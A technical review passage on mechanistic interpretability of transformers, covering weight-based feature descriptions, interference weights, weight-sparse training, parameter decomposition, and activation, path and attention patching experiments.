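WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, describes transcoder features on the assumption that exceptionally large weights are likely to be used, though weights alone cannot establish this. It first multiplies a feature's input vector by the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens that score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 small, or 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then adds the tokens that describe earlier-layer features whose weights into the target feature are more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. Finally, it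 runs the model on each candidate token and keeps the ones that activate the target feature.

WeightLens therefore needs no body of text, but it does run the model. The check is necessary because a threshold of 3 standard deviations is lenient when each layer has about 16,000 features, as in the Gemma transcoders. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in every earlier layer would pass by chance. Many large weights may be interference, which is one reason other researchers correct weights for how often features are active together.

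In GPT-2 small, 58.8% of features received a validated description, compared with 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share dropped in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. The researchers suspect that rotary embeddings contribute to the drop, since GPT-2 doesn't use them and did not show it.

They then compared WeightLens descriptions for Gemma-2-2B with two sets of descriptions that language models had written after seeing texts on which each feature was active. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, and the other from a method called MaxAct*. The scores below are averages over the ten layers tested, on a scale where 1 is best:

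| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on matching texts than on others | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on matching texts | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

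WeightLens descriptions score high on clarity partly by design, because every token in a description has already activated the feature by itself. They score low on purity because a list of correct tokens may still leave out the other contexts in which the feature is active. None of the methods did well on faithfulness, so the descriptions are much better evidence of what activates a feature than of what the feature does to the model's output.

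A weight between two features can be informative even when the weights from the vocabulary are misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights into it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strongest connection to an earlier feature is with one in layer 18 that has large direct weights from "all", "All" and "ALL". That layer-18 feature also feeds the layer-20 feature when the model reads "The team completed all".

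The opposite error occurs with a layer-3 feature that is active on Python code for drawing charts. A layer-2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" has a large weight into it, which makes sense, but the check discards those words because they do not activate the layer-3 feature on their own. The connection may well be real but depend on the surrounding code, so testing it takes more than weights and single tokens.

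### Feature tables for attention heads

WeightLens reads direct connections between transcoder features but does not cover attention heads. One researcher tried to read the heads too, in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using feature dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The experiment produced two tables for each head. The OV table gave the weight from each layer-12 feature, through the head, to each layer-13 feature. The QK table gave the contribution to the attention score when one layer-12 feature is at the query position and another at the key position.

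The researcher found the OV tables generally easier to interpret. In head 0, for example, a feature for references to scientific research had a positive weight to a feature for past participles and auxiliary verbs, which fits how scientists report finished work. A feature for constants in equations had a negative weight to a feature for social equity, perhaps because both relate to the word "equal". Other large entries made no apparent sense, such as the strong negative weight in head 7 from a feature for object properties in computer code to a feature for boys and masculinity.

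Many of the large positive entries in the QK tables paired a feature with itself, so the head would attend from legal text to legal text, or from restaurant reviews to restaurant reviews. In head 7, such entries often belonged to groups of four. In one group, a feature for LaTeX formatting matched itself with a weight of 0.29, a feature for conjunctions matched itself with a weight of 0.27, and the two crossed pairings had weights of about −0.29 and −0.27. This pattern would be expected if the two features lie at opposite ends of one direction that the head reads. The four rows may then describe a single component of the kind that SVD isolates.

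The method may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of table. The calculation left out rotary embeddings, which distorts only the QK tables, and skipped the MLP layer between the head and the layer-13 features, which affects only the OV tables. The feature labels were machine-written and often poor, and a reader who looks through dozens of pairs will find some that seem meaningful. The researcher did not compare the results with shuffled labels to see how many such pairs to expect by chance, and did not test any of the connections on a running model.

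### A map with no attention in it

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, apply weight reading to a whole model at once. They group the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 "parcels", by analogy with regions of the brain, according to the texts on which the features are active. They then compute a "structural connectome", a table of connection strengths between parcels. For an earlier feature with output vector d and a later one with input vector e, the strength is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

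s = (eᵀ · d) / (‖e‖ · ‖d‖)

The entry for two parcels is the average of s over all pairs with the source in the earlier layer.

This formula includes no OV or QK circuit, so the table cannot represent any path that carries information between positions. In a two-dimensional stream where d is (1, 0) and e is (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the table shows no connection. But if a head's OV circuit turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the virtual weight through that head is 1, and the source can drive the target from anywhere earlier in the text. Retrieving a fact about a country named in the question, for instance, involves moving information from the question to the answer, which only attention can do.

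The connections that do appear can also be misleading. The features come from autoencoders trained on the residual stream, so they describe everything in the stream at a given layer, including what earlier layers put there. A feature for country names in layer 10 may have a near-duplicate in layer 15 because the same vector is still in the stream. Their cosine will be high even though no component has computed one from the other. Transcoder features are less prone to this problem because their output vectors describe what an MLP adds. Averaging over parcels can hide strong connections. If two parcels have 100 features each and all the sources are in earlier layers, one pair with a cosine of 0.8 raises the average of the 10,000 pairs by only 0.00008. Positive and negative connections also cancel in the average.

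Sun and colleagues use the map to constrain how they interpret correlations that appear between parcels while the model answers questions, since correlation alone does not establish that one parcel influences another. This is reasonable, but a map that omits attention could lead them to dismiss a correlation that a head does produce. Their detector for false answers uses the parcels' activity and correlations, and their interventions change the activity of whole parcels. Neither depends on whether a particular structural connection exists, so these practical results do not test the map.

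Adding a virtual weight for each OV circuit would fill part of this gap. QK circuits are harder to include because their weights regulate other connections instead of running from a source to a target. A QK weight relates a feature at the query position to a feature at the key position, and it strengthens or weakens whatever the head's OV circuit carries between the two positions. A table with one number for each pair of parcels cannot represent this kind of connection.

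## Large weights that do nothing useful

Composition scores, WeightLens and the parcel map all rely on a large weight as a sign that the model uses the connection. This sign is unreliable because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so even unrelated features have nonzero weights between them, some of them large.

### Why unrelated features are connected

Suppose a model needs three separate connections through a two-dimensional stream, from A to A′, B to B′ and C to C′. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so the most even arrangement sets the three directions 120 degrees apart. If each source writes along its own direction and its target reads along the same one, the virtual weights for these three connections are 1. The other six virtual weights are cos 120°, or −0.5, although the model doesn't need those connections.

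These six weights do no harm while only one source is active, because a negative input has no effect on a target that is already off. If A and B are active together, A′ receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and may fail to activate. The weight from B to A′ therefore hurts the model's performance only on texts where A and B are both active. If such texts are rare, training does little to change the weight.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as linear interactions between interpretable components that pass through the low-dimensional residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Large dictionaries contain many pairs of features where such weights can occur. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs.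 If only one pair in a billion had a large weight by chance, there would still be 50,000 such pairs.

To see how many large weights go unused, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from that model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers call this only suggestive, because the connections may matter on rare texts outside the sample. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because a strong negative weight may itself keep the target inactive whenever the source is active.

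### Correcting weights with coactivation

Ameisen and colleagues remove this interference using the two dataset averages defined earlier, expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted variant TWERA. Both are zero for a connection whose source and target are never active together, however large its virtual weight V. TWERA multiplies V by the source's average activation, weighting each token by the target's activation. The researchers added this weighting because features often respond to unrelated things when they are only weakly active.

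Their example is a feature in the 18-layer model that makes it output the name of a game. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to or from it are hard to interpret or not clearly related to games. When the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more of them made sense. Many unrelated concepts dropped out, while two sensible features from the original ranking, another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top. The virtual weights evidently contained some useful information. But this is a single feature judged by eye, and a ranking that favors features active in the same texts will tend to look sensible even if the connections have no effect.

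TWERA can also give high ranks to connections with very small weights. If a source has activation 10 whenever the target is active, and its virtual weight V is 0.01, its TWERA is 0.1. If another source has activation 10 only 1% of the time the target is active, and its V is 0.5, its TWERA is 0.05. The first connection ranks higher, although it never adds more than 0.1 to the target, while the second adds 5 when its source is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the correction does much more than remove interference.

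Inhibition causes the opposite error. If a source always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so both corrections give the connection a value of zero, even though it can be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress features that make the model decline to answer. A coactivation filter would underrate this connection most where the suppression is most complete.

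Both averages cover only the residual-direct path, so they don't count the influence of a source that reaches its target only through an OV circuit, no matter how often a head carries its output there. Ameisen and colleagues suggest computing a weight through every possible head, but note that these weights are useful only if one also understands what determines where each head attends.

Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts and examined the uncorrected virtual weights between them. Most of the connections were interpretable. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for a sum ending in 5. Addition is unusually easy to study this way because the researchers could run every possible problem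 and see when each feature was active.

A cleaner table of weights can still describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that cross-layer transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step connections. Averaging over texts cannot restore the missing steps.

### A model small enough to check

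Whether a weight is interference depends on its effect on the model's predictions, which coactivation does not measure. Turner and colleagues measured this effect directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits to get the virtual weights. Because the model has no normalization, these weights do not change with the input.

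The result is about 331 million weights in six families. "Tokens" here includes the 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. The families that involve attention have a separate set of weights for each head.

| Family | Number of weights | Role of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | 21.0 million | None |
| Tokens to features | 21.0 million | None |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million | None |
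| Tokens through OV to logits | 83.9 million | Scales the weight |
| Tokens through OV to features | 83.9 million | Scales the weight |
| QK | 104.9 million | The weight helps to set the attention pattern |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, this expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly. The expansion also shows the crowding. The 16.8 million weights from vocabulary tokens to logits all come from multiplying an embedding matrix by an unembedding matrix, which together have only 2.1 million entries. Changing one entry changes thousands of weights, so training cannot adjust each weight separately.

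Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would move if the weight were absent:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight contributes to each logit, p is the model's output distribution, and Var_p is the variance of the contributions under p. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, this reduces to

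½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)]

A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 scores 0.125 on that text. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the same weight scores 0.00005, which is 2,500 times lower. A large weight can therefore have little effect because other paths have already made its target token very unlikely.

The formula for QK weights takes account of what the head would transport. Removing such a weight from the score of position k changes the head's direct contribution to the logits by

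α · (v_k − v̄)

where v_k is what position k would contribute with all of the head's attention, v̄ is the head's current output, and α depends on how much attention moves. A similar term covers the effect through the transcoder features. If every position supplies the same content, the weight scores zero even if it redirects most of the attention.

Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when a weight is removed. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so a positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. For a weight into logit j, removal changes the loss on one token by

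ln(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · 1(j is the correct token)

In the earlier example, a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 when that token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 when it is wrong. The weight therefore lowers the average loss in such cases if the token is correct more than 38% of the time.

### From "IN" to "utions"

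The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one that raises the logit for "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term of the formula is always zero, and any effect the weight has on the output increases the loss. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths override it. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first, "E" came second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations.

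This is stronger evidence of interference than the game feature provides. Tokens and logits are units of the model itself, so a poor feature dictionary cannot explain the strange connection. The researchers also measured the connection's effect on the loss, so they did not have to rely on whether it looked sensible.

Large weights are sometimes useful. One feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, though the top still includes some harmful weights among the helpful ones. Weights can also offset one another. In one newline feature, the position inputs through the direct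 path and through attention nearly cancel.

To survey the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but moderate effectiveness gives little evidence of whether it helps or harms.

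### Why filtering leaves too much

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. (A nat is the unit of the loss when logarithms are natural.) The model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among all 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the weights loses only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every fraction removed.

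The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original model's size, performance dropped badly.

To test whether a better score could remove more weights, the researchers estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights on a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% were dead, meaning that they had no effect. The 47.6% is only slightly above the roughly 44% expected if the sign of each live weight's helpfulness were random. But even when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent remained helpful.

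This is why they think filtering will not produce a sparse, readable model. Helpfulness is close to a direct measure of whether a weight does something useful, and pruning by effectiveness already removes about as many weights as helpfulness would allow, so a more accurate score would remove few others. They attribute the problem to the choice of units. Suppose the model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin them. Written token by token, this rule takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for each group, it takes a single connection plus 2,000 weights to record group membership.

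The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet found the better units for this model. The researchers say that their transcoder still contains features that respond to several unrelated things, and that the four heads probably respond this way too. The density estimate also depends on how much of the helpfulness must be kept. Keeping 90% of the total positive helpfulness in the sample would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, whereas keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the individual removals. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and a longer run might have removed some of the harmful weights.

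The experiment makes ERA and TWERA look better than their faults suggest. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness is quantitatively similar to a version of expected attribution they had adapted to handle inhibition and QK weights. Calculating effectiveness for all the weight families of a large model takes too much compute, so they expect averages of this kind, which take less, to remain useful there.

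### Training models with few weights

Interference would matter less if most connections did not exist. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to a few channels of the stream, and if two components share no channel, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero.

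The researchers then pruned each model to the smallest set of parts that could do a given task. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so routing and content use separate channels.

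Another circuit, which counts nested brackets, averages a signal over all earlier tokens. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and both the full model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one by one, which is not true of dense models.

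Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. In a preliminary experiment, they linked a sparse model to an existing dense one and changed the dense model's output in the expected direction on two tasks.

A more basic problem with pruning is that it can find an accurate circuit even for an absurd task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on most of the tasks it tested, then applied the same pruning method to a task with arbitrary answers. After text such as "when Leo ran," the circuit had to predict "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about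 10 nodes.

In one of the sensible circuits, pruning had also removed the routing. The original model's head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so it attended equally to every token. It worked only because the value nodes it kept were almost inactive everywhere except at the name. The circuit gave the right answers and was easy to read, but it replaced selective attention with a filter on content.

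Some circuits also failed on new sentences. Drori pruned for a pronoun task using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. He blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which he thinks may give larger but more faithful circuits. The circuits are indeed smaller, but their size is not evidence that the full model computes the same way.

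### Sparser connections and different units

Another way to get sparse connections is to constrain the dictionary and leave the model unchanged. In *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Drori trained dictionaries for Pythia-70m, a small open model, together with a mask that sets most virtual weights to zero. The mask is the same for every text, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Unlike a coactivation filter, the mask can keep inhibitory weights.

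The method reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it simplifies what heads transport but not how those patterns are computed. In the version he examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections, many features were never active, and reconstruction was poor. He calls the results ambiguous. He also met the problem of units that Turner and colleagues describe, because a feature that depends on animals in general may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat".

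Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c · V_cᵀ

where each piece reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. SVD has the same form, but its pieces depend only on the matrix, and there can be no more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Here there can be more, and training chooses them by their effect on the model's output. As few pieces as possible should matter at any position, and switching off any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for combinations that do the most damage. This guards against the trick that pruning can exploit, in which removing several important parts happens to leave the right answer.

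They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. Running the model with only those pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which is no better than the original model's loss after 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood an adversary with 20 optimization steps fairly well but broke down completely at 160. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but it is still unclear from this result how closely the pieces match what the model does.

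The method treats attention matrices like any other matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces typically span several heads, so describing heads one at a time would split them up. They describe the QK circuit as interactions between pairs of query and key pieces, and measure each interaction both from the weights alone and on data. One query piece in the second layer responds to some linking verbs, such as "is", and interacts with two key pieces. With one of them, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This explains part of an attention pattern in terms of fixed weights. Neither ERA nor the masked transcoders provide such an explanation.

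Better units do not remove interference by themselves. Pieces of successive matrices still interact through the residual stream, so multiplying them also gives virtual weights. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference among those weights.

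## Perturbing a component and watching what changes downstream

Virtual weights describe connections that a model could use. To find out which ones it does use on a given text, researchers change a component while the model runs and measure what happens in later layers. This forward perturbation captures every route from the changed component to the output, including those through attention patterns, but the routes are hard to tell apart.

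### Changing one activation

The experimenter first runs the model on a text and records the activations. The second run uses the same text, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, such as one head's output at one position, the experimenter overwrites its activation with a different value. The remaining layers then run as usual. The component's effect is the difference between the runs:

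effect = L(run with the new value) − L(original run)

The downstream quantity L can be the activation of a later component or a measure of the model's answer. On the indirect-object task, where the model should answer "Mary" and not "John", the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. If overwriting a head's output lowers the difference to 1.56, the effect is −2.

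The result of perturbing a component depends on the value that replaces its activation. The simplest choice is zero, but later components may rely on the activation's average size. Suppose a head always writes between 9 and 11 units in some direction. Only the variation around 10 depends on the text, but zeroing the head also removes the constant 10, which later layers have adapted to. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head outputs a name, but not which name.

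Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag. He copies the residual stream at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes from "John" to "Mary". In early layers, the answer changes only when he patches the third name, where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token because the inhibition heads carry the information there.

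Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one shows which activations the answer depends on, and Nanda considers this weaker evidence. In both directions, patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here should be completed with a name, so patching does not detect the components that recognize that a name comes next.

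Scaling multiplies an activation by a constant. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) doubled and quintupled features in Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes as tokens. Amplifying any of three features in the last layer moved the predictions for immature cells toward those for mature ones in every cell tested, though the shifts were tiny. An amplified feature may take values that never occur in normal use, so scaling can produce responses that the model doesn't otherwise show.

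### Restricting the change to one path

If changing head A alters head C, A may feed C directly or may feed a head B that feeds C. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a version that takes four runs:

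1. Run the model on the alternative text and save the output of the sending head.
2. Run it on the original text and save the outputs of all heads.
3. Run it on the original text with the sender's new output, hold every other head's output at its saved value, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the original text once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after the receiver respond.

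*Observable Propagation* (2023) uses a shortcut to patch a single connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, it can subtract the sender's old output from the receiver's input and add the new one. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, the MLP layers between sender and receiver respond to the change, so their "direct" effects include paths through MLPs. *HydraHead* (2026) uses "direct effect" for the result of ordinary activation patching, which includes every path. The term is therefore unclear unless researchers say what they held constant.

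Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first testing how each head affects the logits directly. Replacing the outputs of the mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) along this direct path greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name. Replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The researchers next looked for what controls the mover heads. They set aside the values because the OV circuits copy whichever name the heads attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the repeated name that identifies the answer. They then patched every earlier head into only the remaining input, the mover heads' queries, and found four, the inhibition heads, whose replacement lowered the preference for the right name. A changed query can affect a head's output only through its attention pattern,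 so this experiment isolates a routing effect.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They write out the model's computation with a separate copy of the input for each path. Paths hypothesized to be important receive the original text, and all others receive a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.

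Researchers tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model. On this account, the induction heads' values and queries depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on the output of the previous-token head. They scored the account on a scale where 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means that the account does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter.

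| Input to the induction heads | Standard account | Extended account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The extended account lets the token's information reach the induction heads through any first-layer head, but for keys it includes only the current token and the one before it. It helps a lot with values and queries but hardly with keys, and the researchers concluded that the keys also depend on tokens further back. So the standard account of induction leaves out much of what even this small model does, especially what determines where the heads attend.

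### Freezing attention or letting it respond

In an ordinary perturbation, all later heads recompute their attention patterns, so the measured change is the total effect. To measure the content effect, the experimenter has to overwrite every later pattern with the one from the original run. Subtracting the content effect from the total leaves the routing effect plus any interaction between the two. The content effect and this remainder can have opposite signs, as in the earlier example with one head and two positions, so both can be large even when the total effect is small.

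Path patching holds the outputs of other heads constant, so no changed content can pass through them, whereas freezing attention still lets changed content pass through every head in the original proportions.

| What the experimenter holds at its original value | What the measurement captures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Total effect |
| All later attention patterns | Content effect |
| Outputs of all other heads, up to the receiver | Effect of the sender on that receiver |
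| The same, plus the receiver's values | Routing effect through that receiver |

The total effect is the right measure for predicting what the model would do if the component had the new value. The content effect is more useful for finding what information the heads moved in the original run, but it describes an artificial state, like the Aunt Sally sentence with the first "Aunt" changed and the attention still on "Sally". Measuring both effects for the same component takes only one extra run and shows whether attention matters to the result.

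The experimenter must also freeze the attention patterns of all the relevant heads. If they freeze the patterns in only one layer, the change can still redirect attention in the next layer, and the result will be neither the content effect alone nor the total effect.

### Changing attention directly

Researchers can also change where a head attends while leaving the source unchanged. The mildest version, attention knockout, blocks a single edge, so that one position can no longer read from another through a given head. One way to do this is to set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. If three positions have attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, blocking the first raises the others to 0.5 each. The head loses what it read from the first position, but it also reads more than four times as much from the other two, which may cause part of the measured effect.

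In the second, the experimenter sets the share to zero after the softmax. The other shares stay at 0.11, so the only change to the head's output is the loss of A_ij · W_OV · x_j. The head's attention then sums to 0.21 instead of 1, which never happens in normal operation. "Knockout" can also mean removing whole heads, which is how Wang and colleagues use it.

Swapping takes more than one edge at a time. Before its output matrix, a head computes A · V, its attention pattern times its values. With two runs on texts whose positions line up, there are three informative products:

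- A₂ · V₂, the original computation in run 2
- A₁ · V₂, after a pattern swap, which reads run 2's content at the places where run 1 attended
- A₁ · V₁, after an output swap, which brings in run 1's content as well

In the looped-transformer experiment by Wu and colleagues, swapping the attention pattern should produce a different answer from swapping the attention output. Without a swap, run 2 should answer B. Replacing run 2's pattern with run 1's should change the answer to E, which follows run 1's node in run 2's text. Replacing the output instead should give D, run 1's own answer.

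Most swaps gave the expected answer, both in the small graph models and in Ouro-2.6B. The counts for Ouro's 256 pairs show where the failures went:

| Copied from run 1 into run 2 | B | D | E | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patterns of the sixteen selected heads | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Outputs of the same heads | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Patterns of sixteen other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
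| Patterns from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The pattern swap never produced D, so the patterns did not carry run 1's answer. Swapping other heads did nothing, which rules out E being the result of just any disturbance of attention. In half of the 74 failures, Ouro kept its original answer, perhaps because heads outside the selected sixteen continued to read the entry for run 2's own starting point. The wrong-loop patterns often broke the computation but never redirected it to E.

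The success rates for the graph models and Ouro are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues kept every pair for Ouro, but for the graph models they counted a pair only if both original runs had read out the current and next nodes correctly. This left fewer than 4,000 of 5,120 pairs for two of the three graph models. They had also chosen these three because the models' step-by-step predictions sometimes moved forward one node and sometimes two.

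In another experiment, researchers ran the same graph model twice from the same state. In the first run, a trained map steered the model to the next node. In the second, a different trained map steered it two nodes ahead. Copying the second run's attention patterns into the first raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying the first run's patterns into the second raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Both runs used the same text, so the swap redirected attention between parts of that text.

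They also tested whether the selected heads supply the information the rest of the model needs to answer correctly. In Ouro, they replaced the queries in three layers with queries from a run with a different starting person, while keeping the keys and values. Correct answers fell from 251 to 2. Restoring the original outputs of the sixteen selected heads corrected all 249 new errors, while restoring those of sixteen comparison heads corrected none. In the graph models, restoring one selected head corrected 74.0% of the errors, compared with 0.5% for a comparison head.

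In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Molmo-7B, a vision-language model that counts objects by writing each one's coordinates in turn. They replaced the model's attention pattern over the image for one object with its pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest when they swapped the patterns in layer 19. In that layer, the center of the model's attention also matched the written coordinates most closely.

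The swap also affected later steps. When the model received the attention pattern for a later object in its usual order, it continued from that object and skipped those in between. When it received the pattern for an object it had already counted, it didn't start again from there. The researchers infer that the model keeps a record of the objects it has counted. Attention determines which object the model reads next, but this record must lie outside the swapped patterns.

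Many studies swap only the outputs of attention heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for example, replaces the output of each head and uses two controls. In one, the replacement comes from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that does not depend on the tokens. In the other, it patches the same number of heads outside the circuit. These controls help establish that particular heads carry particular information, but they do not separate routing from content, because a head's output already combines its attention pattern with its values.

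### Feature effects in single-cell models

The same procedure can map effects between features. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied it to Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. For each of 200 cells, the method runs the model normally and encodes one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder. It decodes the features twice, once unchanged and once with a single feature set to zero, and adds only the difference to the original activations, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors mostly cancel out. It then runs all later layers with nothing frozen and uses further autoencoders to measure how much each later feature has changed.

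Each pair of features gets two scores. Cohen's d is the average change in the target divided by the standard deviation, and consistency is the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the average. Kendiukhov keeps an edge if |d| is above 0.5 and consistency is above 0.7. Kendiukhov reports 52,116 edges from 120 source features in Geneformer, although the separate counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872.

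About 80% of the edges are "inhibitory", which here means that the target falls when the source is removed. The source was therefore supporting the target, whereas elsewhere the word means that a source suppresses its target. The sign describes the total effect, so a source with an inhibitory edge could have a negative virtual weight to the target and still support it by redirecting attention.

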